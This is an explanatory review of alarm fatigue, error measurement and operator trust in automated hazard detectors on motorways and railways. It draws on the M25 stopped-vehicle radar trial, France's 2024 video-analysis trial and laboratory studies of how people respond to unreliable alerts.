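# Alarm fatigue and operator trust in automated hazard detection on roads and railways

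## How automated hazard alarms work and how their errors are counted

Automated hazard detection uses sensors and software to find dangerous events on roads, on railways or in stations, and to alert a person who can respond. Typical hazards are a car stopped in a motorway lane, smoke in a tunnel, a person on the tracks or an overheating wheel bearing on a freight train. Road and rail companies install these systems largely because their staff cannot watch everything. SNCF, the French national railway, has about 70,000 cameras and a few dozen people to monitor them.

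Some detectors follow fixed rules. An engineer decides, for example, that a vehicle counts as stopped once it has stood still for 12 seconds. Other detectors use machine learning, in which a model learns from training images what a person or a suitcase looks like. Many camera systems combine the two. A learned model finds a person, and a fixed rule raises an alert if that person stands inside a forbidden zone. Both kinds of detector miss hazards and raise false alerts, and engineers count these errors the same way for both.

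The errors matter because they affect how operators behave. Alarm fatigue is a slower or less frequent response to alerts after many false or needless ones. The opposite problem occurs when a system seems so reliable that operators stop looking for hazards it misses.

### From sensor to response

*Détection automatique d'incidents par analyse d'images en tunnel routier* (2025), published by CETU, France's tunnel research centre, describes the automatic part of the process as a chain of four links: the incident, the camera that captures it, the software that analyses the picture, and the alert. People then carry out the remaining steps, a check and a response.

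*Stationary Vehicle Detection System (SVD) Monitoring* (Tyler, Simpson and Hoose, 2016) evaluates a trial of a rule-based radar system on 13 km of the M25, the motorway around London, where the hard shoulder had become an ordinary running lane. Scanning radars roughly every 500 metres sent their data to a central server, where an algorithm identified vehicles that had stopped for more than 12 seconds and assigned each one to a lane and a 100-metre block. Less than a second later, an alert with a time and location appeared on a screen in the control room, where operators check alerts and start a response. An operator could then turn a camera towards the spot to see whether the vehicle was there. National Highways' *Stopped vehicle detection upgrades* lists the possible responses in the present English system, which include warning signs, lower speed limits, a red X over a closed lane and sending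 a traffic officer to the scene. In a tunnel, the operator has further options, such as changing the ventilation or closing the tunnel, according to the *Road Tunnels Manual* of the World Road Association (PIARC).

An alarm system can miss a hazard at any stage, starting with the sensor. The M25 radars covered 96.7% of their intended zone, and bends and gradients affected each radar's range. For cameras, the fullest list of such failures is in the official evaluation of France's 2024 trial of machine-learning video analysis, the Comité d'évaluation's *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025). Knocks, vandalism or maintenance can shift a camera so that the detection zone drawn on its image no longer matches the ground. A weak 4G connection may carry too few frames per second for the software to work. In a dense crowd, people block the camera's view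 of one another. When overcrowding caused difficulties at the Gare de Lyon in Paris on 30 July 2024, none of the cameras set up to measure crowd density had a view of it.

The software then analyses the images. A learned model depends on the images it was trained on, so rain, darkness or an unfamiliar camera height can make its results less reliable. Errors can also come from the software's logic. The French software could not recognise individuals, so if a passenger left a bag and a stranger then stood beside it, the software treated the bag as attended. The detection zone can also cause false alarms. Because the camera image is two-dimensional, a person standing safely on a platform can appear, from the waist up, to be over the track. Staff can shrink the zone to prevent these alarms, but a smaller zone leaves less margin for detecting someone who is sitting on the platform edge and is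 in real danger.

After the analysis, the system applies a threshold, which is the level of evidence needed to raise an alert, and various filters. RATP, which runs the Paris metro, set the speed that counted as a sudden crowd movement so high that it received no such alerts during the Olympic Games. The M25 system withheld alerts when operators had switched them off, for instance around roadworks; when more than four vehicles within 100 metres were moving below 20 mph; and when warning signs were already lit nearby. Each filter is sensible, but each means that a newly stopped car produces no alert at some times and places.

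On the M25, the sound of the radar alert was mixed in with other alarms from the same control-room software, and the evaluators recommended separating them. The alert cleared automatically when the radar registered that the stopped vehicle had left, but in just under 10% of incidents the vehicle was still there. Operators responded to 53.4% of alerts before they cleared. They did not necessarily neglect the rest, because many drivers stop briefly and move on before anyone could react. When operators investigated and confirmed an event, confirmation took 50 seconds on average.

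An alert can pass through more than one group of people. At RATP, staff in a separate room checked each alert first and telephoned the security control room only if it seemed real. The control room then decided whether to send anyone. This screening saves the control room a great deal of work, but it also adds a chance for someone to wrongly dismiss a hazard that the software found. These operator misses need to be counted separately from the detector's misses.

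### Four outcomes and a threshold

At any moment a hazard is present or absent, and the detector raises an alert or stays silent. Four outcomes follow. An alert with a hazard present is a hit, and silence with a hazard present is a miss. An alert with no hazard present is a false alarm. Silence with no hazard present is a correct silence, which the technical literature calls a correct rejection. The detection rate is the share of real hazards that produce an alert:

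detection rate = hits ÷ (hits + misses)

For harmless moments, the false alarm rate is the number of false alarms divided by the sum of false alarms and correct silences. The detection rate and the false alarm rate together describe the detector's performance completely, because the miss rate is one minus the detection rate and the correct silence rate is one minus the false alarm rate.

Signal detection theory explains why the two rates move together. Engineers developed it in the 1950s to measure how well electronic receivers picked radio signals out of noise, and psychologists soon applied it to human observers. Suppose that the detector boils each scene down to one number, the strength of the evidence for a hazard. Scenes with hazards score higher on average, but the scores overlap: a dark puddle on a station floor may score as high as a black suitcase. Sensitivity is how well the detector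 separates hazard from non-hazard. The usual measure, written d′, is the distance between the average score of hazard scenes and the average score of harmless ones, in units of the spread of the scores. If both sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width,

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false alarms per harmless decision)

where z converts a proportion into its position on a standard bell curve.

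Lowering the threshold turns some misses into hits and some correct silences into false alarms, and raising it does the reverse. Moving the threshold does not improve d′; only a better sensor, a better rule or model, or more evidence can do that. Gathering more evidence often increases the time to detect. CEDR, the association of European road directors, notes in its work on stopped-vehicle detection that an agency can often reduce false alarms by accepting slower detection. The 12-second delay on the M25 was such a choice, and the evaluators suggested lengthening it to reduce the number of alerts.

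Signal detection theory assumes that everyone agrees on what counts as a hazard. Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock (2000), in *Fuzzy Signal Detection Theory*, objected that real hazards are often a matter of degree. In air traffic control, for example, American rules define a conflict as two aircraft within 5 nautical miles horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically. But a controller may treat a gap of 8 miles as urgent when many aircraft are climbing and descending, and be untroubled by 6 miles when they are in level cruise. They proposed scoring each event from 0 to 1 by how much of a hazard it is, and computing partial hits and partial false alarms from those scores. Road and rail evaluations rarely use partial scores, but they face the same difficulty. If a suitcase stands alone on camera for a minute while its owner waits just out of view, one assessor will record a false alarm and another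 a correct alert.

Misses are harder to count than false alarms because they leave no record to review. Finding them means watching footage for which the detector raised no alarm. Tyler and colleagues reviewed more than 1,700 hours of video to estimate the detection rate on the M25. In the French trial, the Comité d'évaluation repeatedly asked for checks on samples of footage, but only some of the participating organisations did any. It also wanted staff to stage events, such as leaving a bag or walking into a closed area, to see whether an alert followed. A detection rate deserves little weight without such checks, even if the false alarms were counted carefully.

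### Why most alerts are false when hazards are rare

The base rate is how often the hazard occurs among all the moments or places the detector examines. On roads and railways it is usually tiny, so even a very good detector can give more false alarms than true ones.

If software checks each of 1,000 cameras once a minute, it makes 1.44 million decisions a day. Suppose that 20 of them involve a real hazard, that the detection rate is 90%, and that the software raises one false alarm per 10,000 harmless decisions. The software then produces 18 true alerts, 2 misses and about 144 false alarms a day. Precision, the share of alerts that are true, is 18 out of about 162, or about 11%.

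The detector in this example is excellent. Under the bell-curve assumption, its d′ is about 5, meaning the average hazard scores five standard deviations above the average harmless scene. Its precision is poor because it makes 72,000 decisions for every hazard. Moving the threshold changes the result a great deal, as the following figures for the same detector and day show.

| Threshold | False alarms per 10,000 harmless decisions | Hazards detected, of 20 | False alarms a day | Precision |
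|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 10 | 19.4 | 1,440 | 1.3% |
| As in the example | 1 | 18.0 | 144 | 11% |
| Higher | 0.1 | 15.4 | 14.4 | 52% |

Moving from the middle row to the bottom row removes nine-tenths of the false alarms but adds between two and three missed hazards a day. Moving up one row from the middle finds one or two more hazards but adds about 1,300 false alarms. The best row depends on how bad a missed hazard is compared with a needless check, which the table does not show.

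The example treats each hazard as a single one-minute decision, but a car stopped in a lane for ten minutes gives the software ten chances to detect it. The example also assumes that false alarms are spread evenly, but in practice they cluster. On the M25, 11 of the 294 marker posts in range accounted for 72% of the false alarms for which reviewers could find no cause.

Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) observed that even very sensitive detectors with very strict thresholds often give mostly false warnings, because dangerous conditions are so uncommon. Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997), in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, analysed the same problem in in-car warnings and concluded that only a small proportion would precede a true collision. In a review of how people use automation, Parasuraman and Riley (1997) blamed many false-alarm problems on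 designers who had set the trade-off between false alarms and misses without considering the base rate of hazards.

Silence also has a predictive value, which Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, define as the probability that no critical event is present when there is no alarm. They note that it tends to rise as the base rate falls. In the camera example, there are 2 misses among some 1.44 million silent decisions, so no hazard is present in more than 99.999% of them, even though the detector misses one hazard in ten. An operator who judges the system by experience will find that its alerts are usually wrong and its silences almost always correct, but neither impression reveals the detection rate.

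### What "false alarm rate" can mean

The 144 daily false alarms in the camera example can appear in a report as any of the following figures.

| Denominator | Result |
|---|---|
| Per harmless decision | 0.01% |
| Per alert | 89% |
| Per camera per day | 0.14, or about one a week |
| Per kilometre per day, if the cameras cover 100 km | 1.4 |
| Per operator hour, with four operators always on duty | 1.5 |

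Writers have used "false alarm rate" for several different measures. Parkany and Xie (2005), in *A Complete Review of Incident Detection Algorithms & Their Deployment*, found three definitions in use for American roads: false alarms as a share of all the times the algorithm runs, false alarms as a share of all the alarms it declares, and the number of false alarms per hour or day. They used the first definition in their own comparison. However, a table they reproduce from a 1991 review mixes these measures in one column, listing 0.13% for one of the California algorithms, which apply preset tests to readings from sensors in the road surface, and "1 every 3 hours" for a video system.

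Readers can't tell from that column which system would disturb an operator more. If the California algorithm ran every 30 seconds at each site, 0.13% would mean nearly four false alarms per site per day, or about 370 a day across 100 sites. One false alarm every three hours is eight a day, but from an unstated number of cameras. Converting between the figures requires the number of sites and how often the software runs, which publications often omit.

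Each denominator can also mislead. If the software runs twice as often and the number of false alarms stays the same, the rate per decision halves, although nothing has changed for the operator. The rate per alert depends on the base rate. With 200 hazards a day instead of 20, 44% of the example detector's alerts would be false instead of 89%, with the same equipment and threshold. A rate per kilometre does not account for how many kilometres one person has to supervise. The number per operator hour is the best measure of workload, but it is nearly useless for comparing detectors because it changes with staffing.

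The M25 trial shows how several of these measures apply to the same alerts. The system raised an average of 59 alerts a day. Of those that reviewers classified, 91.4% were true and 8.6% were false. The second figure is the false discovery rate, which English road reports call the "false detection rate". Measured by distance, the same errors came to 0.34 per kilometre per day, against a permitted maximum of 1. A summary table in the evaluation gives this as 0.2 per mile, but the correct figure is about 0.55, apparently because someone divided by 1.6 instead of multiplying. The system met its target either way, but the table understates the rate by more than half.

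England now limits false alarms as a share of all alerts. In 2023 ORR, the road and rail regulator, reported a limit of 15% for this false detection rate and advised caution in reading the new results because the method of calculation had changed. A motorway that met the old limit of one false alarm per kilometre per day could fail the new one if few vehicles stopped there, because with fewer true alerts, the same number of false ones is a larger share of the total.

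Detection rates also depend on how excused misses are counted. According to the motoring magazine Autocar, video from six days of the M25 trial showed 294 stopped vehicles, of which the radar had detected 192, or 65%. The evaluation classed 62 of the 102 misses as "allowable", including some vehicles that had stopped outside the range of individual radars. Excluding those 62 gives 192 out of 232, or 83%. The published detection rate was 86.4%, which matches keeping all 294 vehicles in the count and treating the 62 allowable misses as detections. There may be good reasons to excuse a radar for missing a vehicle beyond its range, but the 65% figure is still the relevant one for a driver stranded there.

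### Correct alerts that nobody needs

A nuisance alert is technically correct but needs no action. In the French trial, for example, SNCF used a learned model to look for abandoned objects in stations and received 270 alerts. Of these, 168 were false, mostly because the software had mistaken station furniture, reflections or puddles for luggage. The other 102 were correct, a precision of 38%. But 81 of those were for cleaning equipment such as buckets, which had been left unattended but needed no action. SNCF considered the remaining 21 alerts relevant, or 8% of the total.

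The Comité d'évaluation distinguished "technical" false positives, where the software is wrong, from "operational" ones, where the software does what its settings require but the result is useless. An alarm about a maintenance worker who has permission to be on the tracks is an operational false positive. The two kinds need different fixes. Better training images may stop a model from confusing puddles with bags, but they won't prevent operational false positives such as an alarm about a cleaner's bucket. Preventing those requires changing the definition of the target, suspending alarms while cleaners are at work, or agreeing on a place to put buckets.

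A detector can have high precision even when few of its alerts are useful. On the M25, more than nine in ten classified alerts were true, but over half of the true ones concerned vehicles in emergency refuge areas, the lay-bys built for drivers who need to stop. About a tenth concerned a vehicle stopped in a live lane, the danger that had prompted the trial.

Terms vary between authors. Lees and Lee (2007), in *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response*, studied collision warnings for drivers and used "unnecessary alarm" for a warning that the designer intended and the driver understands but does not need. They reserved "nuisance" for warnings that the designer did not intend, such as one set off by a roadside object on a bend. The label matters less than whether the person can see why the alert occurred. In their experiment, false alarms reduced drivers' trust,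 while understandable but unnecessary ones did not have the same effect. An evaluation that combines both into a single total of "unwanted alerts" hides that difference.

### Compliance, reliance and trust

In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004), Meyer distinguishes compliance, which is acting when an alarm system raises an alert, from reliance, which is refraining from one's own checks when the system is silent. An operator can do one without the other, for example by answering every alert promptly but still scanning the cameras because the detector has missed hazards before. In theory, compliance should depend on how often alerts are correct and reliance on how often silence is correct, but experiments have given mixed results on how separate the two are.

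Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, treat trust as an attitude, the expectation that a system will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. They treat reliance as behaviour, and use the word for any use of automation, which is broader than Meyer's usage. Trust influences reliance but doesn't determine it, because an operator may trust a system and still have no time to attend to it. Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the system is in the situation at hand. Overtrust exceeds the system's capabilities, and distrust falls short of them. They add that trust can be more or less specific. An operator in a French station would have had reason to trust the alerts for people entering closed areas, which worked fairly well, and to doubt the alerts for abandoned objects from the same software, so a single opinion of the software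 as a whole would have been wrong about one of them.

In a control-room log, alarm fatigue can look like two other problems, since all three leave alerts unanswered. One is overload, when there are more alerts, true or false, than the staff can handle. If each check in the camera example took 50 seconds, as confirmations did on the M25, the 162 daily alerts would take a little over two hours to check. The lower threshold would produce about 1,460 alerts and 20 hours of checking, almost enough to occupy one position around the clock. Extra staff would relieve overload but would not cure alarm fatigue, which comes from the operator's experience of past alerts and can persist on a quiet shift. CETU warns of both together in tunnels, where poorly maintained video detection can swamp operators with false alarms and discredit the system. It adds that missed and late detections also reduce confidence.

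Reasoned disregard is a decision that an alarm is too poor to be worth answering. Manzey and colleagues explain that this can be rational, because an operator who knows the precision of the alerts and the consequences of acting and of failing to act may do best by ignoring every alert. Whether it is rational depends heavily on whether the operator can check the alerts. At 11% precision and 50 seconds a check, an operator spends seven and a half minutes for each real hazard found, which is a modest amount of time if the hazard is a car in a fast lane. If there were no camera and the only possible response were to stop all the trains, the same precision might justify disregarding the alarm or, better, replacing it. Blaming fatigue in such a case would focus attention on the operator's state of mind, although the fault would be in the alarm.

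Operators can also rely too much on an alarm system, which Parasuraman and Riley call misuse. They contrast it with disuse, the neglect of automation that false alarms commonly cause. Over-reliance means trusting the system when it is silent, so counting false alarms cannot reveal it. In the camera example, an operator who stops looking at the screens between alerts will be right nearly every time but will overlook two hazards a day.

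## Experiments on how people respond to unreliable alarms

In most experiments on unreliable alarms, students use a simulated detector. The experimenter decides in advance when it will be right or wrong, and so controls the exact share of false alerts. The simulation uses neither machine learning nor fixed rules, but the results should apply to either kind of software if it makes the same pattern of errors. In field studies, professionals use real detectors, but researchers can't choose how often the alarms are wrong.

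### The cry-wolf effect and probability matching

The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz described the cry-wolf effect in his book *Cry Wolf* (1984). In his experiments, people braced for an electric shock, the experimenter called it off, and the next warning frightened them less. Breznitz attributed this to a loss of credibility. Alarm researchers borrowed the term "cry-wolf effect" for alarm fatigue caused by false alarms.

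Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, had 138 undergraduates work on a demanding hand-and-eye task while aircraft cockpit alarms of low, medium or high urgency went off. A quarter, half or three-quarters of the alarms were true. About 90% of the students answered roughly the share of alarms they could expect to be true, which psychologists call probability matching. The other 10% used an all-or-none strategy.

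Matching the response rate to the percentage of alarms that are true is usually a poor strategy. Suppose a student can't tell true alarms from false ones, and answering a false alarm is as bad as ignoring a true one. If 75% of alarms are true, a student who answers all of them is right 75% of the time. A student who answers 75% of them at random is right only 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25). If 25% are true, a student who ignores every alarm is right 75% of the time, and matching again gives 62.5%.

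Matching is even worse on a railway, where missing a real hazard does far more harm than answering a false alarm. In the earlier example of 1,000 cameras, 11% of alerts were true. An operator who answered only 11% of alerts, without looking at the picture first, would leave 16 of the 18 true alerts unanswered each day.

Getty and colleagues measured how quickly people respond to warnings of varying precision. Participants earned bonuses for accuracy on a tracking task and for fast responses to the warnings. They responded quickly when precision was high, but at middle-to-low precision their responses formed two clusters, one fast and one slow. An average response time would have described neither cluster, so a control room that records only averages could overlook a group of very late responses.

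### Whether false alarms and misses do separate damage

Meyer's theory implies that compliance and reliance are separate, so false alarms should reduce only compliance and misses only reliance. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) tested this prediction with 32 students in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, which *Human Factors* published in 2007.

Each student used a joystick to hold a drifting target in place. They also had to monitor a deliberately awkward gauge lower on the screen and press a key if its needle left a safe range, such as 5,500 plus or minus 800. The needle left the range in half of the 80 scored trials, which lasted 30 seconds each. One group had no help, and the other three had a voice alert. The researchers told students in those three groups whether their alert was perfect and, if not, which kind of error to expect.

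| Aid | Hits | False alarms | Misses | Correct silences | Seconds to respond to a true alert | Student's sensitivity (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | – | 0.91 (same failures, no alert) | 3.03 |
| Perfect | 40 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 0.41 | 3.20 |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 | 32 | 0 | 8 | 1.69 | 2.04 |
| Prone to misses | 8 | 0 | 32 | 40 | 0.37 | 2.61 |

One faulty aid was right in 40 of the 72 cases where it gave an alert, and the other was right in 40 of the 72 cases where it gave no alert.

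Students with the false-alarm-prone aid answered 93% of the true alerts, compared with 96% with the perfect aid, but took about four times as long, apparently because they read the gauge before pressing the key. They still accepted 35% of the false alerts. Students with the miss-prone aid answered every true alert at full speed and watched the gauge closely enough to catch 95% of the failures the aid missed.

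The false-alarm group's behaviour when their aid was silent contradicted the prediction. The aid never missed a failure, so during silence they could safely have ignored the gauge and concentrated on the joystick. But their joystick control in silent trials was clearly worse than the perfect-aid group's, which suggests that they kept checking the gauge. False alarms reduced both compliance and reliance, while misses reduced only reliance. The false-alarm group were also worse at detecting failures than students with no aid.

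Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are easier to notice than misses. A student who reads the gauge after a false alert sees the mistake at once, but may not learn of a miss until the trial ends. Repeated visible mistakes could lower trust in the whole system, even when it is silent. But the false-alarm group also heard 72 alerts while the miss group heard 8, and the interruptions alone may have disturbed their joystick control. The design cannot separate the two explanations, and each group had only seven or eight people. Later experiments, with aids between 55% and 100% reliable, found that misses also lowered compliance a little. False alarms mainly reduce compliance with alerts and misses mainly reduce reliance on silence, as Meyer's theory predicts, but each also has some effect on the other response.

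### Cases where more false alarms went with better performance

*Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, a study of student pilots, suggests that a detector that alerts less often is not always the better choice. The pilots did a tracking task that stood in for flying while an alert helped them watch for conflicting air traffic. As the alert became more prone to false alarms, they complied with it less, but their tracking improved. A likely reason is that an alert with a low threshold seldom misses anything, so the pilots could ignore the traffic display while the alert was silent. Students in the gauge experiment could also have relied on their aid's silence but did not, perhaps because the aid gave a false alarm in 80% of the trials with no failure.

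The most relevant laboratory work for roads used a full-scale simulator of a traffic control room, or traffic management center (TMC), at the Georgia Tech Research Institute. Sobhi and Kelly (1999) summarise it in *Human Factors Recommendations for TMC Design*. The simulated detector imitated software that reads traffic sensors and reports a possible incident when, for example, traffic is slow and dense over a short stretch. Some engineers wanted to minimise false alarms so that operators would not start ignoring the system. Based on operators' performance, Sobhi and Kelly recommended the highest hit rate and shortest delay that a designer could practically achieve, even though this meant more false alarms. A follow-up experiment raised both the hit rate and the false alarm rate further. Operators again did better, and the researchers found no evidence that the extra false alarms had increased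 their workload.

The advice applied only if operators could easily identify and dismiss false alarms. Each report in the simulator opened a menu that let the operator report the incident, reject it as false, mark it as a duplicate or log it for later. Sobhi and Kelly also proposed that the system should suggest which camera to look at. The result might have been different without such tools. Because the better detectors also found more incidents and found them sooner, the experiments support accepting extra false alarms in exchange for those gains, but do not show that the false alarms themselves were harmless.

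Evidence from working professionals comes from air traffic control, where a rule-based program projects the paths of aircraft and alerts the controller if two are due to pass too close together. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, examined radar tracks around 497 such alerts at five American facilities and found that 47% of the alerts were false. Facilities with more false alerts did not have more true alerts that went unanswered or were answered late, which suggests that controllers had not learned to disbelieve the alerts. These facilities also did not have more cases of aircraft coming too close together.

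The radar tracks suggest this was because controllers had often seen the conflict coming and changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded. For them the alert was a backup to their own monitoring. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control*, a 2007 study for the US Federal Aviation Administration, found that controllers did not respond to most alerts, and that many alerts were very brief. As on the M25, an unanswered alert need not mean neglect. The controller may already have dealt with the problem.

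A 47% false share is low compared with the shares in many road and rail systems, and the study covered only five facilities, so it can't rule out a cry-wolf effect where nearly every alert is false. Other air traffic studies report much higher shares. In *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008) estimated that 62% of conflict alerts and 91% of low-altitude warnings in the en route phase were nuisances. They based the estimate partly on whether and when controllers responded, so they may have counted some wrongly ignored warnings as nuisances. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024) reports that expert reviewers judged 313 of 315 conflict alerts over 11 months in a West African airspace to be false. Controllers there therefore had almost no experience from which to learn that an alert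 could be real.

### Camera operators with and without automated detection

An automated camera system should be compared with operators working without one, who often achieve little. In *See no evil*, Hodgetts, Vachon and colleagues review studies of CCTV control rooms in which one person watched up to 50 screens or was responsible for as many as 175 cameras. In laboratory studies, performance declines with as few as four scenes to watch at once. Operators cope by choosing where to look based on recent incidents, habit and sometimes prejudice, such as following young men in hooded sweatshirts.

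Few experiments test what happens when software helps people monitor video. Suss, Lafond and colleagues (2015), in *Applying the principles of cognitive systems engineering*, complained that developers of intelligent video surveillance largely ignored its effect on the operator. Rogowitz, Topkara and colleagues (2015), in *Perceptual evaluation of visual alerts in surveillance videos*, used one of the better designs. Each participant watched surveillance video in three sessions on separate days, under three conditions. In the first condition, simulated alerts marked every event but also produced many false alarms. In the second, alerts marked 70% of events with fewer false alarms. The third had no alerts.

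In the first session, participants reported almost twice as many false events with alerts as without them, because they reacted to the computer's marks before judging the picture. By the later sessions they had learned to discount false marks, and their false reports fell just as sharply. They reached their highest precision with the detector that marked everything, but only after practice. This is close to the opposite of alarm fatigue. Exposure to false alerts taught people to tell them from true ones, presumably because they could see the evidence on the screen.

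Training had a similar effect in an experiment with a real machine-learning detector from the widely used YOLO family. Ameen, Stone and colleagues (2024), in *Hybrid Security Systems*, asked 30 people to find abnormal behaviour in a 20-minute video of a crowd, first without the model's marks and two weeks later with them. One of the two groups had a training session on surveillance skills beforehand. With the model's help, both groups became faster. Untrained people found more but also made more mistakes, while their trust in the system and their confidence rose. Trained people missed less without making more mistakes. But the unaided session always came first, so practice may account for some of the improvement.

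Better displays can also help people use an imperfect detector. *Hotspot* describes an interface that combines noisy computer-vision results with live video. The interface supported operators' tasks better than ordinary video with little or no automation. In *Semi-automated CCTV surveillance*, Dadashi, Stedmon and Pridmore (2013) found that workload fell when a simulated system gave reliable information about its confidence. Network Rail, which runs Britain's railway infrastructure, cooperated with the study.

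None of this shows whether operators miss more unflagged events once a system is in place. Rogowitz and colleagues found that people were more likely to respond to an event if an alert flagged it, but this compares flagged events with unflagged ones. The important comparison for safety is between responses to an unflagged event with the system running and responses to the same event with no system.

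The nearest evidence comes from other monitoring tasks. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* reviews research on complacency, in which people check an automated system less often than they should and performance suffers. Complacency tends to be worse with highly reliable systems. In one experiment in the review, people noticed more of the automation's failures when it failed often, but still fewer than people who did the whole task by hand. An operator with a mediocre detector may therefore be less alert to the hazards it misses than an operator with no detector.

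Radiology researchers have studied the same problem with software that marks possible tumours on breast X-rays. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* (2023) reports that correct marks reduce the number of tumours people miss, but that over-reliance on the marks can undo some of the benefit. According to *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search* (2024), the harm is particularly strong when the marks appear at the start rather than after the reader has made a first decision. The title suggests that readers may stop searching too soon after finding a marked item. They can then miss an unmarked one without having any opinion about how trustworthy the software is. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people’s decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, likewise caution against attributing all such errors to excessive trust.

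A camera operator could look at a recorded clip unaided before seeing the marks, but could not do this with hundreds of live feeds. The finding is more relevant to whether an operator who opens one flagged camera also looks at the rest of the scene.

### Rare targets and the checking of alerts

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even if each target is just as visible. This is called the rare-target effect, or low-prevalence effect. Searchers get used to answering "nothing there" and come to need stronger evidence before reporting a target, which signal detection theory describes as a rise in the person's own threshold.

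*Physical Security Operators and Cognitive Science* (Speed, Wooy and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States in which 58 people searched for a perfect letter T among Ls. Each person did 1,000 trials. Depending on their group, the target appeared in 500, 100, 10 or only one of the trials, and it always appeared in the last. In the group that had only one target, 1 of 14 people found it.

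The rarity of targets can't fully explain that figure. Detection was close to 50% even when half the trials had targets, so the task was hard. Nobody in the group with 100 targets found the one on the last trial, and the researchers could not explain why. The bias towards answering "no target" is a firmer finding, and it appeared even when targets were common.

A second Sandia experiment more closely resembled the work of checking alerts. In *Characterizing Human Performance*, Speed, Wheeler and colleagues (2021) simulated an alarmed fence and showed people 1,000 videos of what had set it off. Most were nuisance alarms from birds, other animals or weather, and a few showed an attacker. The researchers wanted professional guards but could recruit only 12 people from the laboratory's general staff, and the attackers were too easy to see. Participants' bias towards "no threat" still followed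 the expected pattern.

Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. *The message matters* (2024) cites estimates that readers of breast X-rays miss 20–40% of cancers at first screening, and research on specialists in a working clinic that identifies the rarity of cancer as one cause.

The effect is a strong argument for automated detection, because a detector makes hazards more common in what the operator views. In the 1,000-camera example, a hazard is present in one of every 72,000 camera-minutes of raw video but in one of every nine alerts, so hazards are 8,000 times as common in the alerts.

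A lower threshold loses part of that gain. At a precision of 1.3%, only one alert in 75 is for a real hazard, and the experiments suggest that operators will more often check a true alert and fail to see the hazard. This differs from the cry-wolf effect because the operator responds promptly but still dismisses a real hazard, so neither response times nor the number of answered alerts would reveal the error.

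### Experiments on AI detection since 2025

Researchers have recently begun to test how people judge the errors of AI detectors in transport. Müller (2025), in *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation*, showed participants sequences of images of people near railway tracks. Red highlights marked the people a learned model had supposedly found, but Müller had placed the highlights by hand to control the errors. Participants rated the system's performance from 0 to 100.

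In the second of three experiments, with 33 participants, perfect detection scored 95, sequences with a false alarm scored 79 and sequences with a missed person scored 65. The location of the missed person mattered most. Missing someone on the track close in front of the train lowered the score to 38, while missing someone far away and clear of the train's path left it at 80. Participants marked the system down for the danger although Müller had told them explicitly that it could not judge danger and only had to find people.

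Part of the gap between misses and false alarms came from this concern with danger. For people and objects outside the train's path, misses scored lower than false alarms only when the person or object was close to the train. False alarms did more harm in the gauge experiment, but the two studies measured different things. Müller's participants could see every miss on the screen and had no alerts to answer. An operator in a control room has to answer every false alarm and will never learn of most misses. An auditor and an operator may therefore rank the same two detectors in opposite orders.

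Müller cites work by Huegli and colleagues (2025) in which a detector's mistakes worsened people's performance without reducing their trust in it. Asking operators whether they trust an alarm is therefore a weak way to check whether it helps them.

*Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (2025) used a simpler task, sorting shapes with the help of an automated cue. People sought the cue's help more when the task was hard, and a wrong cue then made them less efficient. A good cue clearly helped on hard tasks when its reliability stayed constant through a block of trials, but the benefit was less apparent when reliable, unreliable and unaided trials came in random order. A camera network that detects hazards well at some sites and badly at others looks more like the random order, although an operator knows which camera an alert came from.

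Designers still have little evidence about which errors people would rather accept. Ugarov et al. (2026), in *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality*, point out that the usual guidance on thresholds assumes people weigh false alarms and misses equally. They designed a laboratory experiment to measure what people will give up for better warnings. Müller's ratings suggest that the assumption of equal weight is wrong for trains, at least when the system misses a person on the track.

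### From the laboratory to the control room

Alerts are much more frequent in the laboratory than in a control room. In the gauge experiment, a failure occurred once a minute on average, and students in the false-alarm group heard 72 alerts in 40 minutes. The M25 radar raised about 59 alerts in a day. The students also saw a green or red screen immediately after every trial, which showed whether they had been right. Operators get no such feedback when they and the detector both miss a hazard, unless someone reports it or a supervisor inserted it as a test, so they have far less chance to learn how good the system is.

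The harm from false alarms may shrink or grow over time. Rogowitz and colleagues found that three sessions were enough to remove most of the early harm, so single-session studies may exaggerate it for tasks in which operators can see the evidence. But months of alerts that are almost all false could also make operators habitually dismiss them, an effect no two-hour study would capture. None of these experiments followed operators for that long.

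The direction of several effects seems to carry over to professionals. Specialists miss rare cancers, and *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* found complacency in experts as well as novices. But there is no good reason to expect the effects to be the same size, so that a real operator would respond four times as slowly because the students did, or ignore exactly as many alerts as are false.

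How much operators can do besides answer the alarm probably matters as much as their experience. Air traffic controllers direct the aircraft and track where each is going, so they could act before the alert. Hodgetts and colleagues describe CCTV work as passive by comparison, since the operator has no influence over the people on screen. Someone watching 175 cameras is unlikely to see a trespasser before the software does. A motorway operator is somewhere in between, because they can't steer the traffic but sometimes already know about a breakdown from a driver's phone call.

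## Stopped-vehicle radar on England's motorways

England installed stopped-vehicle radar because some of its motorways no longer have a hard shoulder. On these "all lane running" motorways, the former hard shoulder is a permanent traffic lane. A driver whose car breaks down has to reach an emergency area (formerly called a refuge area) or stop in a lane with traffic coming up behind.

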